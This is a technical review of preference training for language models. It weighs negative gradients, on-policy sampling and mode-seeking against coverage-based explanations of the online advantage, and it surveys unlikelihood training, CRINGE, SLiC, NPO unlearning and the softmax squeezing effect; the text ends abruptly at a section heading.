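# Negative gradients and mode-seeking objectives as explanations for the gains of on-policy preference training

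## Two differences between online and offline preference training

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train it to make good answers to example prompts more likely. Next, in preference training, they adjust the model using judgements about which of two answers is better. They add this stage partly because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

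Online preference training methods have the model generate new responses during training and learn from their scores. Offline methods use a fixed set of responses collected beforehand. Online methods usually produce the better model, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the successful methods lower the probability of bad responses as well as imitating good ones, and so concentrate the model's probability on a few good answers, while imitation alone would spread it over all of them.

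### Preferences, rewards and the penalty

A language model assigns a probability, π(y | x), to every possible response y to a prompt x. This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the model as a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model at the start of preference training, normally straight after supervised fine-tuning.

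The data are preference pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes a recipe in which the fine-tuned model writes two responses to a prompt and a human labeller picks the better one. Often another AI picks instead. Each record holds the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response, but no score for either.

To get from an order to a score, most of this literature relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that the labeller's choice depends on the difference between two rewards:

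P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the better response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes no prediction. The model is a simplification. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use it for most of their analysis in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, but note that it is not a reasonable assumption once a dataset pools the labels of many raters.

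A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers usually start from the fine-tuned language model, give it an output layer that produces a single number, and minimise −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) over the pairs. This is ordinary classification, with a loss that is small when the preferred response scores well above the rejected one.

The aim of preference training is then to find the policy that maximises

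average reward − β · KL(π || π_ref)

where the average runs over responses that the policy itself generates. KL(P || Q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(P/Q) over samples from P. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as P puts probability where Q has little. The number β sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging that price. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of responses it learned from, so a policy that wanders off can collect high scores for bad text. And without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

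This objective has an exact solution, the target policy, which is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference policy gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the rarer one has a reward one point higher. The target policy gives the rarer response a probability of about 45% when β is 0.5, and more than 99.9% when β is 0.1. A modest difference in reward can therefore require a large shift in probability, depending on β, and the methods differ in how they make that shift.

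### Why the online advantage is surprising

In the classic online method, developers first fit a reward model to the preference pairs. The policy then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy, which generates the next round of responses. The algorithm is usually PPO (proximal policy optimization). REINFORCE is an older and simpler alternative.

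Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best-known offline method. Rafailov and colleagues observed that the formula for the target policy can be solved for the reward, which equals β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards. DPO therefore takes the loss for fitting a reward model, replaces the reward with β times the policy's log-ratio, and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or any generation. IPO (identity preference optimization) uses the same log-ratios with a squared loss, which pulls the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses towards a fixed size.

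The advantage of online training is odd because both methods start from the same preference pairs. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) contrasts this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the environment gives each new attempt a true score, so it is clear why new attempts help. In online preference training, a model trained only on the original pairs scores the new responses, and no human looks at them. For this reason, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh et al., 2024) classifies the whole online procedure as a form of offline reinforcement learning with a learned reward model.

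Swamy and colleagues argue that the advantage of online training is puzzling because a reward model can only lose information from the preference pairs, and sampling from one's own policy adds none. They also proved that online and offline training arrive at the same policy under idealised conditions, chiefly that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions and that the optimisation is exact. Real training meets neither condition fully, so online methods can still do better in practice, but their advantage must come from some gap between the ideal conditions and real training.

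The advantage of online training is fairly well documented. Swamy and colleagues point to academic, industrial and open-source comparisons that all favour it, and Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, still treat it as a fact that needs explaining. But there are exceptions. For example, in the paper that introduced DPO, DPO matched or outperformed PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

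### Where responses come from, and which way the loss pushes

Under the different names, nearly all of these methods repeat one operation. Take a response, compute the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make it more likely (the gradient of its log-probability), multiply by a coefficient, and move. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, use this as a common form for the whole field:

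update = average over responses from some source of [coefficient × gradient of log π(y | x)]

Written this way, a method has to settle where the responses come from and what coefficient each one gets.

In on-policy sampling, the responses come from the current version of the policy, while offline training uses a fixed set of responses. Many online methods are not strictly on-policy, because generating text is slow and they take several training steps on each large batch. By the last step, the policy has drifted from the one that generated the batch. PPO reuses samples this way, but stops responses from contributing once their probability has changed too much. Conversely, a DPO dataset generated by the reference policy is on-policy, but only for the first step. Zhao and colleagues also warn against confusing online versus offline, which concerns whether data collection continues during training,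 with on-policy versus off-policy, which concerns the source of the responses. A training loop that kept collecting new responses from a different model would be online and off-policy.

A positive coefficient raises the response's probability, and a negative one lowers it. Tajwar and colleagues call an update with a negative coefficient a negative gradient. The term covers only updates in which the loss explicitly lowers a particular response's probability. Positive-only training has no such updates, but it can still make a bad response less likely as a side effect, because probabilities sum to one and raising the probability of one response must lower the probability of something else.

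Comparisons between methods often change both the source of the responses and whether training pushes any of them down. For example, PPO trains on fresh samples and pushes some of them down, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses uses old responses and pushes none down. If PPO does better, either difference could be the reason. Comparing PPO with DPO removes the second difference, since both push some responses down, but it also changes the form of the loss and adds a separate reward model. Tajwar and colleagues sorted the common methods by both differences, roughly as follows.

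| Methods | Source of responses | Negative gradient? | What the update does |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, REINFORCE | Current policy | Yes | Raises responses that score above the batch average and lowers those below it |
| DPO, IPO | Fixed dataset | Yes | Widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected response |
| Online best-of-N, RAFT, ReST | Current policy | No | Raises the responses that score highest and discards the rest |
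| Supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses | Fixed dataset | No | Raises the preferred response and ignores the rejected one |

Best-of-N draws N responses to a prompt, scores them, and trains on the highest-scoring one as if it were a human-written example. RAFT and ReST repeat much the same process, each time generating responses, filtering them by reward, and training on those that remain. DPO is marked "yes" for a negative gradient because its gradient contains the rejected response's log-probability with a minus sign.

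The entry for REINFORCE needs an argument because its textbook form multiplies each response's gradient by the reward, which need not be negative. If a reward model gave only positive scores, REINFORCE would push up the probability of every sampled response, with a stronger push for the better ones. In practice, people first normalise the rewards by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which keeps the updates from being too noisy. For example, in a batch of four responses, rewards of 2, 3, 5 and 6 have a mean of 4 and become about −1.1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.1. The first two responses are now pushed down instead of up, although their original rewards haven't changed. PPO normalises in the same way, so it belongs in the same row.

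This difference is partly real and partly a matter of how rewards are centered. Swamy and colleagues use the fact that if every response earned the same reward, the REINFORCE update would average to zero over the policy's own samples. Subtracting a constant from the rewards therefore does not change the average update. With unlimited fresh samples, even all-positive rewards would lower the probability of below-average responses, because better responses would gain probability faster, at their expense. In the small batches used in practice, however, the sign of the reward determines whether the update pushes each sampled response's probability up or down. The argument also depends on fresh samples, since an update with equal rewards does not generally average to zero over a fixed dataset.

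Reward-weighted regression, which Tajwar and colleagues also studied, can use the same normalised rewards but exponentiates them before multiplying. An exponential is always positive, so even a terrible response gets a tiny push up instead of a push down, and the method counts as positive-only.

### The hypothesis

Tajwar and colleagues proposed that on-policy sampling and negative gradients help because both make training mode-seeking. Here, "mode-seeking" describes how a policy approaches a target it has not yet matched. Forward KL, KL(target || policy), penalises the policy for giving low probability to responses the target makes likely, so it tends to spread probability over all the good responses. Imitation corresponds to forward KL. Reverse KL, KL(policy || target), penalises the policy for producing responses the target makes unlikely, and tends to concentrate probability on some of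 the good ones. On this account, a policy that concentrates early on a few good responses improves faster than one that tries to cover them all. Since developers rarely train until the loss reaches its minimum, faster improvement can produce a better final policy.

The stronger hypothesis examined here is that much of the advantage of online methods comes from the negative gradient, which lowers the probability of bad responses and thereby concentrates the policy on good ones. These two effects can occur separately. Tajwar and colleagues count online best-of-N as mode-seeking even though it has no negative gradient, and a loss could in principle lower the probability of bad responses without concentrating the policy on good ones.

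Testing the hypothesis requires varying whether training uses negative gradients while keeping the source of responses fixed. Adding a term that lowers the probability of rejected responses should improve a policy trained on a fixed dataset, and removing the negative coefficients should worsen one trained on fresh samples. If concentration is the mechanism, training should also shift probability onto a subset of good responses, not just away from bad ones. The benefit should be largest when the best responses are rare under the reference policy, because more probability has to move.

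The most direct evidence against the negative-gradient hypothesis would come from running DPO on both fresh pairs and a fixed dataset. Its gradient pushes down the probability of the rejected response in both cases, so if DPO still does better on fresh pairs, the presence of a negative gradient cannot account for the difference. Kim and colleagues build their theory on this comparison and explain the difference by coverage, which is roughly how well the sampled responses represent what the target policy would produce. In their account, each round of training moves the policy closer to the target, so the next batch is more informative. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) also explains the gap through coverage, but focuses on the coverage of the offline dataset. Swamy and colleagues argue instead that judging a response is often simpler than writing one, so it is easier to learn a good judge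 from the pairs than a good writer, and online training then searches only among policies that are optimal under some simple judge. Neither explanation gives the negative gradient a special role. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that a negative gradient helps more on fresh responses than on stale ones. That may be right, but then the source of the responses is also part of the explanation.

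Evidence that the probability taken from rejected responses goes to responses that are no better would also count against the hypothesis. This can happen because a contrastive loss such as DPO's depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and that gap can widen while both fall. Tang and colleagues raised a possibility opposite to the hypothesis, that the contrastive loss is part of what limits offline methods. If so, a loss closer to plain imitation should shrink the online advantage.

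## Losses that lower the probability of unwanted text before preference optimization

Negative gradients are older than preference optimization. From 2019, researchers used them to correct particular faults in language models, such as insults, endless repetition and self-contradiction. The models were small by later standards, but some experiments already applied negative gradients to text the model had just generated. Researchers also faced the problem of when to stop lowering the probability of unwanted text, which later losses had to solve.

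### Reversing the sign of ordinary training

Ordinary training minimises −log π(y | x), which raises the probability of y. The simplest way to make a response less likely is to flip the sign and minimise log π(y | x). This is called gradient ascent, because it climbs the ordinary loss instead of descending it. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, applied it to recurrent networks, a common kind of dialogue model at the time. They wanted to minimise the rate at which the model produces bad responses, and the gradient of that rate is

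average over the model's own responses of [c(x, y) × gradient of log π(y | x)]

where c is 1 for a bad response and 0 for any other. Descending this gradient amounts to running REINFORCE with a reward of −1 for bad responses and 0 for the rest.

Their actual procedures were looser. For hostile replies, they wrote 500 hostile sentences by hand and searched for inputs that made the model likely to answer with one of them. When the search succeeded, training lowered the probability of that sentence given that input. For stock replies such as "I don't know", they had the model answer the training prompts and lowered the probability of any of its own replies that made up more than a set share of its recent output. Both procedures mixed in ordinary training on real conversations, and both stopped lowering a reply's probability once it no longer met the criterion.

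On a dataset of film subtitles, the search succeeded for 40.7% of the hostile sentences before training and 5.8% afterwards. On a separate list of similar sentences that He and Glass kept out of training, the rate fell from 36.6% to 12.2%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 70.8 to 77.9, but it was 68.8 and 74.1 in two runs with longer lists, so the size of the effect is unclear. On telephone conversations, the most common reply fell from 37.4% of the model's output to 9.8%, about the same as in the human data.

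Gradient ascent had side effects because it lowers the probability of every token in a bad sentence, including harmless ones. Words like "you" and "are" became improbable in normal text, so He and Glass had to exempt the most frequent tokens from the penalty. The marker that ends a reply appears in every negative example, so it also lost probability, and the model began to produce rambling, ungrammatical replies. Exempting the marker completely made replies extremely short, so they applied a tenth of the normal penalty to it.

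### Unlikelihood training

Later in 2019, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, took on repetition. They trained a 16-layer Transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages by always choosing the most likely next token, a procedure called greedy decoding. About 44% of the four-token sequences in its continuations were duplicates, against 0.6% in human text. Asked to continue a list of languages, the model wrote "Portuguese" over and over. Welleck and colleagues blamed the training objective itself, and added a second loss for each unwanted token c:

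−log(1 − p(c | preceding tokens))

This is small when c is improbable and large when c is nearly certain.

The token-level form runs during ordinary training on human text. At each position, the unwanted tokens are those already in the passage, except the true next token. This needs no labels, but the model trains only on contexts that people wrote. In the sequence-level form, the model continues the first 50 tokens of a passage with 100 of its own, and the loss penalises each generated token that belongs to a repeated n-gram (a run of n tokens). About half the updates use this loss and the rest use the original loss. The sequence-level form therefore already trained on negatives from the current model, although they were decoded greedily instead of sampled.

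| Training | Repeated four-token sequences, greedy decoding | The same, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | | |

Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable. The sequence-level form reduced repetition more than the token-level form after only 1,500 updates, and it didn't hurt perplexity. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-generated negatives, because the two forms also choose their negatives by different rules. On GPT-2, a larger pretrained model, sequence-level training cut repetition from 50.6% to 4.2%, but perplexity was worse than after ordinary fine-tuning on the same text (18.5 versus 15.8).

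In a side experiment, Welleck and colleagues penalised a random tenth of the tokens the model wrote, whether or not they were repeats. Repetition under greedy decoding on the validation data still fell from 42.9% to 25.3%, compared with 13.0% when they targeted actual repeats. The choice of negatives therefore mattered, but some of the benefit came from weakening the model's favourite choices in general. Penalising a random 90% of the tokens didn't reduce repetition at all, and the model used only half as many distinct tokens as before.

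These results suggest that negative gradients don't always concentrate a policy. When a model trained with both forms of unlikelihood generated text by beam search, its continuations contained 19,100 distinct tokens, up from 9,500 and close to the 19,800 in human text. He and Glass also found more varied replies. In both cases the model already favoured the unwanted text, so lowering its probability spread probability over other text. Whether a negative gradient concentrates or spreads a policy must therefore depend partly on which responses it makes less likely.

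### Why one penalty has a floor and the other does not

Let p be the probability of an unwanted token. The two penalties have these gradients:

gradient of log p = 1 × gradient of log p

gradient of −log(1 − p) = p / (1 − p) × gradient of log p

The second line follows because the derivative of −log(1 − p) with respect to p is 1 / (1 − p), and the gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p. The gradients of the two penalties point in the same direction and differ only in their coefficients.

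The two penalties differ in how strongly they push down the token's logit, the raw score that the network computes before converting scores into probabilities. The gradient of log p with respect to the token's own logit is 1 − p, so the plain penalty (gradient ascent) pushes the logit down with a force of 1 − p. The unlikelihood penalty pushes it down with a force of p. When the token has a probability of 90%, the forces are 0.1 and 0.9. At 1%, they are 0.99 and 0.01. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on tokens that the model is already unlikely to produce, while unlikelihood pushes hardest on likely ones.

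The plain loss, log p, goes to minus infinity as the probability p of the unwanted text approaches zero. Each tenfold cut in p lowers the loss by another 2.3, whether p falls from 10% to 1% or from one in a billion to one in ten billion. An objective containing only this loss has no minimum, so training can keep lowering p indefinitely. The unlikelihood loss, by contrast, cannot fall below zero, and cutting p from 1% to 0.1% lowers it by only 0.009. Lowering p indefinitely is a problem because all of a model's outputs depend on the same parameters, so a step that makes a negligible response even rarer also disturbs the model's other outputs. He and Glass limited this effect with their stopping rules.

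Unlikelihood works on tokens but not on whole responses. A response of 50 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a total probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. If p were this probability, the coefficient p / (1 − p) would be practically zero from the start. People therefore apply the loss token by token, which again penalises harmless tokens along with the ones that make a response bad.

### From labelled contradictions to ranked responses

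Most faults are harder to detect by rule than repetition. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) took their negative examples from Dialogue NLI, a dataset that marks whether one sentence in a conversation follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their offline method trained on the consistent sentences as usual and applied −log(1 − p) to every token of the contradictory ones.

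Before unlikelihood training, the model gave contradictions a lower perplexity than neutral sentences (12.5 against 36.7), probably because a contradiction reuses most of the words of the sentence it contradicts. It rated the neutral sentence more likely than the contradiction only 18% of the time. Training raised this to 78% and the perplexity of contradictions to 248.9, while perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. With whole conversations as context, the gain was smaller, from 36.8% to 69.8%. The model scored ready-made sentences in these tests, so they don't show how often it contradicted itself when writing its own. Training also raised the perplexity of one class of consistent sentences from 17.5 to 26.6, even though Li and colleagues included such sentences among the positive examples. This increase didn't occur with whole conversations.

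An unlikelihood loss names the token to avoid and leaves open what should replace it. CRINGE, which Adolphs, Gao and colleagues introduced in *The CRINGE Loss* (2022), supplies an alternative. For each token of a bad response, it samples another token from the model's own top few predictions and compares their logits, s⁻ for the bad token and s⁺ for the alternative:

loss = log(1 + e^(s⁻ − s⁺))

The loss is −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻), the Bradley-Terry loss applied to two tokens, where s⁺ is the alternative token's score and s⁻ is the bad token's. Its gradient lowers s⁻ and raises s⁺ with equal magnitude, σ(s⁻ − s⁺), which shrinks as s⁺ rises above s⁻. The method assumes that the model's other top predictions are reasonable, which may not hold for a weak model.

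The first negatives came from labelled datasets. Adolphs and colleagues then had the trained model answer the training prompts, labelled its answers good or bad with a classifier, added them to the data and trained again. On prompts containing toxic language, a 400-million-parameter dialogue model gave safe replies 59.4% of the time before this training. Unlikelihood training raised that to 86.7%, one round of CRINGE to 94.5%, and the repeated version to 99.9%. The last figure overstates the method's performance because the classifier that labelled the training data also graded the test, although a second, unrelated safety test showed the same trend. In text the model wrote itself, the repeated version scored 96.5% on avoiding contradictions, against 92.3% for unlikelihood training. In open-ended conversation, the second round brought no average gain and slightly worse results on unfamiliar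 topics.

In the same year, Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, moved the comparison from tokens to whole responses. Their method, SLiC, has a fine-tuned model write several candidate outputs for each training prompt and ranks them by their similarity to a human-written reference. For a better candidate y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, the loss is

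max(0, δ − log π(y⁺ | x) + log π(y⁻ | x))

The coefficients are +1 for the better candidate and −1 for the worse one until the better candidate's log-probability exceeds the worse one's by the margin δ. After that, both are zero. With δ = 1, a pair stops affecting this loss once the better candidate is about 2.7 times as likely as the worse one. An extra term keeps the model close to its starting point, but about 85% of the benefit remained without it.

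SLiC raised a 2-billion-parameter model's ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, from 44.3 to 48.0 on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The gain was only 0.2 points on XSUM, another news dataset. SLiC also made the model's probabilities a better guide to quality. As the search for the most probable output widened, the original model's summaries eventually got worse, while those of the SLiC-trained model kept improving.

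The last step before DPO was replacing similarity to a reference with human preferences. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) did this for summaries of Reddit posts with a 770-million-parameter model. It compared training on preferred summaries alone with training on pairs. It also compared training on a fixed human-labelled dataset with training on samples from its own fine-tuned model. The table gives the share of summaries that an automatic judge preferred to the human-written reference. The fine-tuned model scored 45.0% before this training.

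| Source of summaries | Preferred only | Preferred and rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset, written by other models | 51.7% | 82.9% |
| The fine-tuned model's own samples | 65.4% | 86.2% |

Using the rejected summaries added 31 points on the fixed dataset and 21 on the model's own samples. Switching from the fixed dataset to the model's own samples added 14 points without rejected summaries and only 3 with them. These results are early support for the view that the negative gradient matters more than where the responses come from.

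These numbers need some caution because the judge was the same ranking model that had labelled the model's own samples. Training on pairs also produced longer summaries, roughly 38 to 41 words against 28 to 31. On the fixed dataset their length kept growing, so Zhao and colleagues used the judge to choose when to stop training. Human raters did confirm the main difference. In a four-way comparison, they chose the summary from paired training 73% of the time and the one from training on the best samples 5% of the time, and the advantage held among summaries of similar length. But the samples all came from the model before this stage, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of fresh samples during training.

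### Negative preference optimization

After DPO appeared, researchers also adapted its loss to remove text from a model. Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain examples, such as private or copyrighted text. The standard method was gradient ascent on those examples. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that this often ended in what they call catastrophic collapse, where the model lost its general ability and produced gibberish. They traced the collapse to the constant push described above, which continues at full strength after the model has forgotten an example.

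Their alternative, NPO, takes DPO's loss and deletes the preferred response. What remains is

loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))^β)

The update is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by a weight:

W = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

At the start π equals π_ref, so W is 1 and the two methods agree. W shrinks as the response becomes less likely than it was under the reference policy. With β = 1, a response that has become a thousand times less likely gets a weight of about 0.002. With β = 0.1 the weight is still about 0.67, and as β approaches zero NPO approaches gradient ascent. Because W depends on the ratio to the reference policy and not on the probability itself, even a response with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ starts with a weight of 1. NPO can therefore work on whole responses, while unlikelihood cannot.

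NPO makes the model drift from its starting point more slowly than gradient ascent does, but the drift continues. Zhang and colleagues proved this for a simple logistic regression with nearly unrelated examples, where the distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO with Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about 200 invented authors and must then forget some of them. A method passes if a statistical test cannot distinguish the model's behaviour on the forgotten authors from that of a model never trained on them. With 1% of the authors to forget, gradient ascent reached its best result at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. At 5%, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors, which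 supplies positive examples, passed while keeping most of the model's general ability. Giving more weight to this ordinary training also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it preserves the form of a good answer while NPO removes the facts.

NPO has since become a common point of comparison in unlearning research. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses it with β = 0.9 in experiments on models that handle images and text. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes its stability to the lower bound on its loss. This is equivalent to the shrinking weight, since a loss that is bounded below must flatten out as log π falls without limit. In September 2026, *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* still described NPO as a stabilised form of gradient ascent, though that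 paper is about recovering supposedly forgotten prompts, which is a separate matter from making a response improbable.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, studied what text becomes more likely when NPO makes unwanted text less likely. They ran NPO on TOFU with two small Llama 3.2 models, collected the final models' answers, and used saved checkpoints to test whether each NPO update would have made those answers more likely. The updates did so throughout training, although the loss specifies no replacement for the unwanted text. This is partly expected, because the same updates produced the final models, but it suggests that the removed probability was not scattered at random.

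## Where probability goes when one response is pushed down

When training lowers the probability of one response, which others gain probability depends largely on the softmax, which converts logits into probabilities, and on how likely that response was initially.

### One step on a softmax

Suppose a prompt has a few possible responses and the model stores a separate logit z for each. The softmax gives response j the probability

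p(j) = e^(z_j) / (sum of e^(z_k) over all responses k)

Pushing down a response l means taking a step that reduces log p(l). The derivative of log p(l) is 1 − p(l) with respect to its own logit and −p(j) with respect to any other logit. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore makes these changes:

change in z_l = −η (1 − p(l))

change in z_j = +η p(j), for every other response j

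When response l is pushed down, every other logit rises in proportion to its response's probability, so the most likely alternatives gain most. Ren (2025) explains the intuition in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. The probability of l falls when its own logit falls or when the softmax denominator grows, and raising the largest logit makes the denominator grow fastest.

A higher logit does not guarantee a higher probability, because the denominator has changed too. Take four responses and a learning rate of 1:

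| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| After pushing down A | 45% | 36% | 12% | 6% |
| After pushing down D | 71% | 21% | 7% | 1% |

Pushing down A, the most likely response, flattens the distribution and raises the probability of every other response. Pushing down D sharpens the distribution. A gains 11 points, of which about 4 come from D and about 7 from B and C, even though B and C were not penalised.

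For small steps, a short formula covers both cases. The change in log p(j) is the change in z_j minus the average change of all the logits, weighted by probability, which works out to

change in log p(j) ≈ η × [p(j) + p(l) − S]

where S is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the responses. Here S is 0.435. When D is the target, only responses with a probability above 38.5% gain, which leaves only A. S is never larger than the highest probability, so a small push on the likeliest response never lowers any of the others. When one response dominates, S is close to 1, and a push on a rare response lowers everything except the dominant one.

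### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this flow of probability towards the most likely alternative the squeezing effect. They proved that, for a softmax layer on top of fixed features, the penalised class always loses probability and the most likely of the other classes always gains it. The formula above also reproduces three tendencies they describe: the other classes are more likely to gain probability if they started with more of it, and the effect is stronger when the distribution is already peaked or the penalised class is already improbable.

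In an example with 50 classes, when all were about equally likely, pushing one down spread its probability evenly over the rest. In a peaked distribution, pushing down the top class moved its probability to three other likely classes and left the rest almost unchanged. In the same distribution, pushing down a class with a probability of about 10⁻⁵ raised the top class sharply and lowered all the others, including the three likely ones.

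A language model applies a softmax over tokens at each position, not over whole responses, so "likely" and "unlikely" have to describe each token in its context. Even a response the model has just written is improbable as a whole, although most of its tokens were likely.

### How an update spreads to other responses

In a real network the logits are not independent. They all come from the same parameters, so a step on one response also moves similar ones. Ren and Sutherland approximate the effect of one update on the log-probabilities of another example as

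change ≈ −η × A × K × G

G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits of the training example. K measures how similar the network's representations of the two examples are by comparing the gradients of their logits. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability, which keeps the probabilities summing to one. In a network that reads handwritten digits, for example, training on a picture of a 4 also raises the probability of the label "4" for pictures of a 9, because K is large for that pair, but it hardly affects predictions for digits that look different.

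To test this on language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on samples of 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred response, the rejected response, ChatGPT's rephrasings of each, unrelated answers, and strings of random words. During supervised fine-tuning, the preferred response became steadily more likely. Its rephrasings became more likely at first and then less likely, and the random strings became less likely throughout.

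During DPO, the rejected response lost probability faster than its rephrasings did, and its rephrasings lost probability faster than those of the preferred response. This is expected if changing the probability of one response affects similar responses more. But the preferred response eventually lost probability too, which is known as likelihood displacement, and so did the other tracked responses.

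The missing probability went to the model's top choices. Ren and Sutherland took the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred response and added up the log-probabilities of these tokens. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The model predicts each of these tokens from the preceding words of the preferred response, not from the other top tokens, so together they don't form a real response. The rise shows that the distribution sharpened at each position, but not which complete answers became more common. The probability of other responses fell faster after longer supervised fine-tuning, which fits the theory because that stage makes the model's predictions more peaked.

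### Why old negatives squeeze more

Ren and Sutherland attribute the danger to off-policy negatives. People or other models wrote most of the responses in a typical fixed dataset, so many of the rejected tokens are unlikely under the policy. Pushing them down resembles pushing down D in the example. Responses sampled from the current policy consist mostly of likely tokens, so pushing them down is closer to pushing down A.

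Negative gradients concentrate the policy, but concentration alone can't explain the online advantage. Old negatives concentrate the policy most in a single step, yet offline training, which uses them, usually gives the weaker model. The result depends on whether the probability goes to good responses, and the squeeze moves it to whatever the model already favoured.

Because fresh samples change from round to round, Ren and Sutherland did not track DPO on them. Instead, they ran supervised fine-tuning on the existing rejected responses as well as the preferred ones, which made the rejected responses more likely before DPO began. Two AI judges compared answers from a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model trained this way with answers from one trained with the usual procedure. The table shows how often each judge preferred the modified version.

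| Passes of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The modified model started slightly worse, as expected after training on rejected answers, and ended better. The top tokens also gained less probability than in the usual procedure. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the judges disagree and 51.5% of about 1,000 comparisons is indistinguishable from a tie. The modified procedure also trains on twice as many responses before DPO, which could explain part of the gain. Ren warns against using it when rejected responses contain harmful material, and suggests training on a variety of acceptable answers instead.

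Sharpening can also happen when responses are sampled from the policy. Ren and Sutherland point to an older reinforcement learning experiment in which rewards ranged from 0 to 1. Shifting the range to −0.5 to 0.5, which introduces negative gradients, made the model's distribution more peaked.

### When a positive and a negative push meet

DPO raises one response while lowering another. At a single softmax, if the two pushes are equally strong, the terms in p(j) cancel and the squeeze disappears. The preferred response's logit rises by η, the rejected one's falls by η, and the others don't change. In the earlier example, with B preferred and D rejected, B rises from 25% to 49% and A falls from 60% to 43%.

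Ren explains that the squeeze still occurs in practice because the upward push on the preferred response and the downward push on the rejected one cancel only where both responses have the same preceding text. After the first word on which they differ, the model predicts their tokens in different contexts, so the pushes act on different distributions. Ren also points to the downward pushes from other prompts in the dataset, which each have little effect on a given preferred response but together can outweigh the direct upward push.

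Ren tested this with a tiny model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before, using random positive and negative sequences. Training on the positive sequences alone flattened the predictions, while training on both made them more peaked. Ren summarizes this as "positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite." Since random sequences contain no information about quality, the experiment shows that a policy can concentrate without learning which responses are better. A sharper distribution after preference training is therefore weak evidence that the policy has learned to give good answers.

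Similarity between right and wrong answers causes a separate problem, which affects fresh samples too. Ren studied it in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an online method that samples several answers to a question and pushes down those that score below the group's average. One question asked how many odd primes there are below 30. A wrong answer listed the primes correctly but left out 29 when counting them, so it gave eight instead of nine. Pushing down the whole answer also lowers the probability of its correct steps, which right answers share.

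Ren reduces the penalty on tokens in wrong answers when the tokens' gradients resemble those of right answers. This improved the average scores of several Qwen2.5 models on mathematics tests. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin (2025) removes the DPO training pairs that contribute most to likelihood displacement and recommends using pairs whose two responses are sufficiently distinct.

### Weaker pushes on easy negatives

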